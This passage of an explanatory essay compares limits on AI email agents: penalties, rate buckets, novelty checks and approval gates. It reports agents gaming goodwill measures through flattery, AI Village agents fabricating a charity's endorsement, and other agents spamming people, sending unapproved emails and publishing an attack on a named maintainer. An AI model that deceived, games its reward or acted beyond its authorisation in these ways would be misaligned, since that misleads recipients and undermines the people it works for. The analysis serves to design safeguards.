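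This is a serious warning for any public score of senders' reputations. The score Microsoft Research proposed would be harder to fake because it depends on verified identities. Dana's private record of how people respond to her is less exposed, since Ruth has little reason to open false accounts. But like the score of an agent with four ratings, it rests on very few data points. If Ruth writes to Dana four times a month, one gushing reply can noticeably raise Ruth's average, and the agent could get one by flattering Ruth the day before Dana checks.

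### What the remedies cost

Dana could stop rewarding the agent for the measure and use it only as an alarm. If Ruth's replies become slower, the software tells Dana, but the agent's reward doesn't change. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI similarly promised to block a release over worrying signs even if users in a trial liked the new model. But Dana has to investigate each alarm herself, and the agent doesn't learn to write better emails.

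Developers also have to keep the alarm's results out of training. Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from their training data. In the booking test, this stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder to detect. If a developer trains Dana's agent on which emails set off the alarm, the agent may learn to cause the same harm in ways that don't set it off.

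Capping the reward takes less effort, because the agent could send the first draft that is good enough instead of searching for the best-scoring one. *Embedded Agency* explains that typical outputs avoid extremal failures, and that optimising too hard leads outside the typical range. In the earlier example with flattering lies, suppose the agent sends the first draft that scores higher than about five in six honest drafts. It needs about six attempts, and the average effect on goodwill is 0.7, slightly better than picking the best of ten. If it waits for a draft that scores higher than 98 per cent of honest drafts, the average falls to 0.1, because about a fifth of the drafts that pass are lies.

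So the cap has to be set in the right place, but Dana won't know how common the lies are. A cap can also become a target. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) describes how airlines began to treat a limit on crews' working hours as the number of hours to aim for. A cap also doesn't make the measure more accurate. When Gao and colleagues penalised the model for straying from its usual answers, the effect was much the same as stopping the training early.

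Dana might combine several measures, so that improving one at the expense of the others brings no reward. This works only if they fail in different ways. Flattery could raise the rate, warmth and speed of replies all at once, so combining those three would protect her very little. Manheim makes the same point about schools: testing more subjects doesn't help if students cheat on all the tests. She would do better to add a measure that flattery can't easily change, such as the number of promises the agent has made in her name. Each addition makes the score harder to understand, though, and if the software averages the measures, the agent can still make up for a broken promise with enough warm replies.

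Asking recipients later is the best way to deal with the delay between a message and its consequences. Three months after the event, Dana could ask six of the 60 people whether her emails had been a nuisance. The agent wouldn't know whom she was going to ask, so it would have to treat everyone well. But if it had mistreated only one person, Dana would have a one in ten chance of asking them. Each question also uses up a little goodwill, and people may be too polite to answer honestly. Dana can check some things without bothering anyone, such as whether a promised lecture took place or an endorsement was real.

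Finally, the developer could keep the measure hidden from the agent and out of its training. Manheim notes that secrecy tends to become less effective as people work out what earns rewards. Dana's agent reads her inbox, so it can see the replies even if it never sees the score. A company that keeps the measure out of training but tries 20 versions of the agent and releases the one with the most replies has still optimised the reply rate. To keep the measure reliable, the company would have to stop using it for decisions like this, even though that is where it would be most useful.

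None of these remedies makes it safe for an agent to search as hard as it can for the highest score. Checking facts and promises before scoring the drafts would help more than most of them. If such a check removed nine in ten of the flattering lies in the earlier example, picking the best of 100 drafts would raise goodwill by 1.1 on average instead of lowering it by 1.1. Picking the best of 1,000 drafts would still lower goodwill by 0.9 on average, because the agent would often find a lie that the check had missed.

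## Which limits would have stopped the recorded incidents

Agents have already sent people unwanted messages, and a few of these incidents are documented in enough detail to consider which limit would have helped. Any answer is a judgement about what might have happened, since nobody can rerun the incidents with a limit in place.

The answers also depend on how strict each limit is. This section assumes that the penalty uses a language model's estimate of the goodwill lost, and that the reversibility classes require approval only for actions whose damage nobody could repair. It also assumes that the rate limit is the bucket of five messages with one new token a day, that the novelty check includes all four of its questions, and that the approval gate covers every message.

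### A refusal that became an endorsement

The AI Village gives agents from several companies their own computers, internet access and a shared chat, and sets them open-ended goals. In 2025, one goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents began emailing charities about it. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the project's own account by Tekofsky, reports that only one charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives wrote separately to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both representatives turned the tool down.

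Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a charity that had replied must have reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" their work, and the agents exaggerated the claim as they repeated it. Sonnet 4.5 told another charity that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, but an OpenAI agent in the Village had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the refusal it received, but after dozens of emails it was claiming that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

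For another goal, the agents made a daily puzzle game and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. This time they began making false claims after about five to ten emails, except for Sonnet 4.5, which started at once by claiming to have followed someone's channel "for years". In two weeks the four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails for the two goals, and most contained false statements. Only a few dozen emails reached anybody, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

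With the bucket, each agent could have sent at most 5 + 14 = 19 emails in the two weeks, so the four agents could have sent at most 76, about a quarter of the 300 they attempted. If 36 of the 300 reached someone, about nine of the 76 would have at the same rate. A single bucket for the whole project would have allowed 19 emails, and about two would have reached someone.

But many of those emails could still have been false. An agent with a full bucket could send its tenth email by the fifth day, and Sonnet 4.5 needed fewer than that. The slower pace would have helped mainly by giving people time to notice. Once the buckets were empty, someone checking the sent mail would have had four emails a day to read instead of about 21.

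A novelty check would have held all 300 messages for review, because the agents were writing to strangers. A reviewer would need ten hours to read them at two minutes each, but one who had seen Heifer's refusals would probably have stopped the campaign after a few drafts. A reviewer who didn't know about the refusals might have believed the endorsement, which sounds like something a charity would say. Software that showed the source of each claim would have helped, as long as it looked up Heifer's own emails. Opus 4.1's notes contained both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of "social proof", and the model apparently didn't notice that they conflicted.

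A penalty would have been much weaker, because emails to strangers use up little of the sender's goodwill. If Sonnet 4.5 had estimated the effects itself, it would probably have recorded Heifer's refusal as a gain. The reversibility classes would have helped only if the software had detected that the endorsement was false and classified it as serious.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two agents from other companies, sent seven emails each. GPT-5 also made up endorsements, while Gemini's emails were truthful. Seven emails are too few to show that Gemini would have stayed truthful, since most of the Claude agents were also accurate in their first puzzle emails.

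### Thanks from a machine

On 25 December 2025 the Village's goal was to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to thank well-known programmers, and within half an hour it had emailed Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum and Rob Pike, who helped to create the programming language Go. Willison (2025) reconstructed the sequence from the project's public logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. Opus 4.5 got Pike's address from the record of a code change on GitHub. That autumn, emails had not reached most of the charities and journalists because their addresses were invented, but people lost that protection once an agent could look up real addresses.

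Opus 4.5 took several sessions to write the email, then confirmed that it had gone out by checking that its Sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. It had no procedure for checking whether Pike would want the email. Pike replied in public that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry. He objected to the money and resources that AI companies use, and to being thanked by one of their machines for simple software.

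According to the project's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, van Rossum and the programmer Dan Abramov also complained. Another version of the summary, in Slashdot's *Rob Pike Angered by 'AI Slop' Spam Sent By Agent Experiment*, puts the number of appreciation emails in the hundreds. After the complaints, the agents wrote elaborate documents about consent and, again without being asked, built a platform where people could sign up for acts of kindness.

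The decrease-only penalty probably would not have stopped the email to Pike, because it leaves an agent free to say thank you. A language model would probably have rated a warm, detailed note as welcome or at worst harmless. A weight that rises with each complaint would have made the agents more cautious, but only after they had sent many of the emails.

People can misjudge such a note as well. Adam Binksmith, who helped create the AI Village, told Willison that the reception was more negative than the team would have predicted. A reviewer with the same expectations might well have approved the email to Pike, which was polite and openly signed by an AI, but would have been more likely to object to a plan to send hundreds of these notes to strangers. The approval gate therefore looks stronger here if it covers the plan as well as the drafts.

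Pike's note was the agent's third of the day, so a full bucket would have let it through. The bucket would still have stopped most of the hundreds of notes. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* reports that the Village had grown from four models to ten by then. Ten agents with full buckets could have sent at most 60 notes on the first day and ten on each day after that.

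The project responded by changing the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited email. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted little of anyone's time, but conceded that the team probably should have made the change when the agents began writing to charities. Willison at first considered the new prompt a poor substitute for turning off the agents' email accounts. He then realised that agents with free use of a browser could open new accounts, so the prompt was needed as well. A rule in the prompt is probably less likely to be lost than one given in conversation, like the instruction to wait that OpenClaw lost before it deleted Summer Yue's emails, but it still works only if the model follows it.

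The emails also used up goodwill toward Anthropic, which makes the model but had nothing to do with the experiment. Some people were outraged at the company because the emails were signed "Claude Opus 4.5". A budget kept by the AI Village would not have recorded that loss.

### Five hundred messages

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, started using OpenClaw in January 2026 to email him a news digest at 5.30 every morning. He then gave it access to iMessage. Boyd says it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts (*OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, 2026). He changed the program's code himself to make it safer. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Bloomberg that the tool wasn't finished and was meant for technically skilled people who understand the risks.

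A rate limit is designed for this kind of failure. The bucket would have allowed at most six messages on the first day. Nylas's suggested limit of 200 a day would have let 200 of the 500 messages through if they had all gone out in one day. The tighter limit would not have interfered with the digest Boyd wanted, which was one message a day.

Whether a penalty would have worked depends on what went wrong, which is unclear from Boyd's account. If the model chose to send each message, a large enough penalty might have stopped it. If a fault in the surrounding program kept sending messages, a penalty would have had no effect, because the model's objective played no part in sending them. The bucket would have worked in both cases if it was separate from the part that failed.

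The other checks would have been less suitable. A novelty check might have held some of the messages to Boyd's other contacts but let through those to his wife, since she was not a new recipient. No single text did irreparable damage, so the reversibility classes would have let them all through. An approval gate would have spared his contacts but left Boyd with 500 drafts to review, and he would surely have switched the agent off well before finishing them.

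### An email that did no harm

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026), Instinct sent an innocuous but unapproved email for Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, on 21 August 2026, and she then disconnected the assistant from her email. Instinct's operator, Spear Street Technology, later said it took early users' security concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions.

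None of the limits based on harm to the recipient would have stopped this email. A penalty would have been close to zero, a single message would not have exceeded any bucket's limit, and an ordinary email rarely does irreparable damage. A novelty check would have held it only if the person or the subject was new. A ten-minute outbox delay might not have helped either, because Stanton said it happened at night, when she may not have been looking.

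An approval gate would have stopped the email because Stanton hadn't agreed to it. The goodwill at stake was her own towards her assistant. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) quotes her post saying that each successful action earns a little trust but "one unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero". That is far harsher than losing five units for an offence and gaining one for a welcome message. An assistant that people judge this way has a strong reason to ask first, even when it is right about the email.

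Jason Yeh, another early user who is also an investor, asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations, and it booked a table with a steep cancellation fee. International Business Times' *AI Assistant Startup Instinct Rockets to $2.5 Billion Valuation in Weeks* reports that Yeh expected the company to cover the $200. A spending cap could miss this, because a restaurant may charge nothing until someone cancels. Labels separating tools that only read data from tools that make commitments would have worked well. Software could have allowed the search and held the booking without having to judge how anyone would feel.

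### A blog post about Scott Shambaugh

An agent can also damage someone's reputation by publishing. The blog AI Weirdness describes an agent that submitted code to an open-source Python project that didn't accept AI-generated code. When Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's maintainers, blocked it, the agent wrote an angry blog post that named him and called him a prejudiced gatekeeper. Six days and many posts later, someone who claimed to be the agent's operator said they hadn't told it to write attacks. The instructions they shared weren't obviously hostile.

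Shambaugh thought a person who found the post would probably ask him about it or look up what had happened. He was more worried that an employer's AI would read it while reviewing a job application and side with the agent. Deleting the post wouldn't remove it from every system that had already read it, so a public accusation against a named person is an action nobody can fully repair. Software that made such posts wait for approval would have held this one.

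The bucket would have allowed the blog post and ten more in the following six days. The novelty check applies to recipients, and a blog post has none. The approval gate depends on the operator, who might have stopped the post or might have found it funny and approved it.

A budget or penalty based on the operator's goodwill would have barely restrained the agent, because the operator was anonymous and had little reputation to lose. The agent was damaging Shambaugh's reputation. Counting what other people stand to lose, as Alamdari and colleagues did with their caring coefficients, would have given the agent a reason to hold back.

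### Comparing the limits

The table gives a rough judgement of whether each limit alone would have stopped each incident. When a novelty check or a reversibility class holds a message, a person still decides whether to send it, so "yes" in those columns assumes that the person would have refused.

| Incident | Penalty | Reversibility class | Novelty check | Rate limit | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
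| Emails to charities and journalists | Unlikely | Only if the software spotted the false claims | Yes | About three quarters of them | Probably |
| Thank-you notes | Unlikely | No | Probably | Most of them, but perhaps not Pike's | Probably, if it covered the plan |
| Boyd's 500 messages | Depends on the cause | No | Some of those to other contacts | Nearly all | Yes |
| Stanton's email | No | No | Only if the person or subject was new | No | Yes |
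| Post about Shambaugh | Unlikely | Yes | No | No | Depends on the operator |

The approval gate does best, but the table assumes an attentive reviewer. If a reviewer had judged all 300 Village emails separately and caught 13.6 per cent of them, the rate in Anthropic's test, about 259 would still have gone out. But the emails were similar, so a reviewer who caught one might have ended the whole campaign.

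The rate limit works best when an agent repeats itself, and it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. It would have kept the Village agents' emails few enough for someone to read properly, so the two limits would probably have worked better together than either column shows.

The novelty check's question about combinations is meant to catch an agent putting the wrong people in the same conversation, which happened in none of the five incidents. Suppose Dana asks her agent to get quotes from three lawyers, and it writes to all three in one thread. Each lawyer learns that she is comparing them and who the others are. The email may be courteous and accurate, and the bucket counts it as one message.

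If Dana has dealt with each of the lawyers before, on the same subject and in the same role, only the question about combinations triggers a warning. If they are all new to her, the first question triggers one too, and the extra warning could make things worse. Dana expects a warning about new people because she asked the agent to find some, so she may approve the email without noticing that it is a group thread. The software should therefore list every question a message has failed. Better still, it could ask her, "Should these three people know about each other?"

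### Annoyance that nobody reports

These incidents became known because the AI Village publishes its logs, Pike is famous, and 500 messages are hard to overlook. Those reasons have little to do with how common they are, so we can't use these incidents to estimate how often agents annoy people or what share of the annoyance a given limit would prevent.

Even in the Village, most recipients' reactions are unknown. If the agents sent 200 thank-you notes, the three people named as objecting make up 1.5 per cent of the recipients. Hejlsberg, for example, may have enjoyed his note, or he may have deleted it and thought slightly less of the people involved.

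Much unwanted email never becomes an incident. AI Weirdness describes one agent sending its writer six emails within a minute, and calls that getting off lightly. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, notes a sharp increase in promotional emails that read as if a user had told an agent to find 500 people, write each of them a customised message, and send it from the user's own account. Sloan finds these emails "fundamentally dishonest". If each recipient spends half a minute on one, a campaign of 500 takes more than four hours of other people's time.

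An approval gate wouldn't stop such a campaign, because the user asked for it and would approve the drafts. Nylas's limit would spread it over three days. An attention bond might stop it, but only if the recipients' mail systems required one.

The recorded incidents are also an unfair test of the penalty, which does worst in the table. A penalty for each request, or a separate balance for each person, is meant to limit losses that build up gradually among people who know each other. If Ruth grows tired of Dana over ten polite requests, she may just take longer to answer the eleventh. No journalist or incident database would report that, so a collection of incidents can't show whether a penalty would have prevented it.
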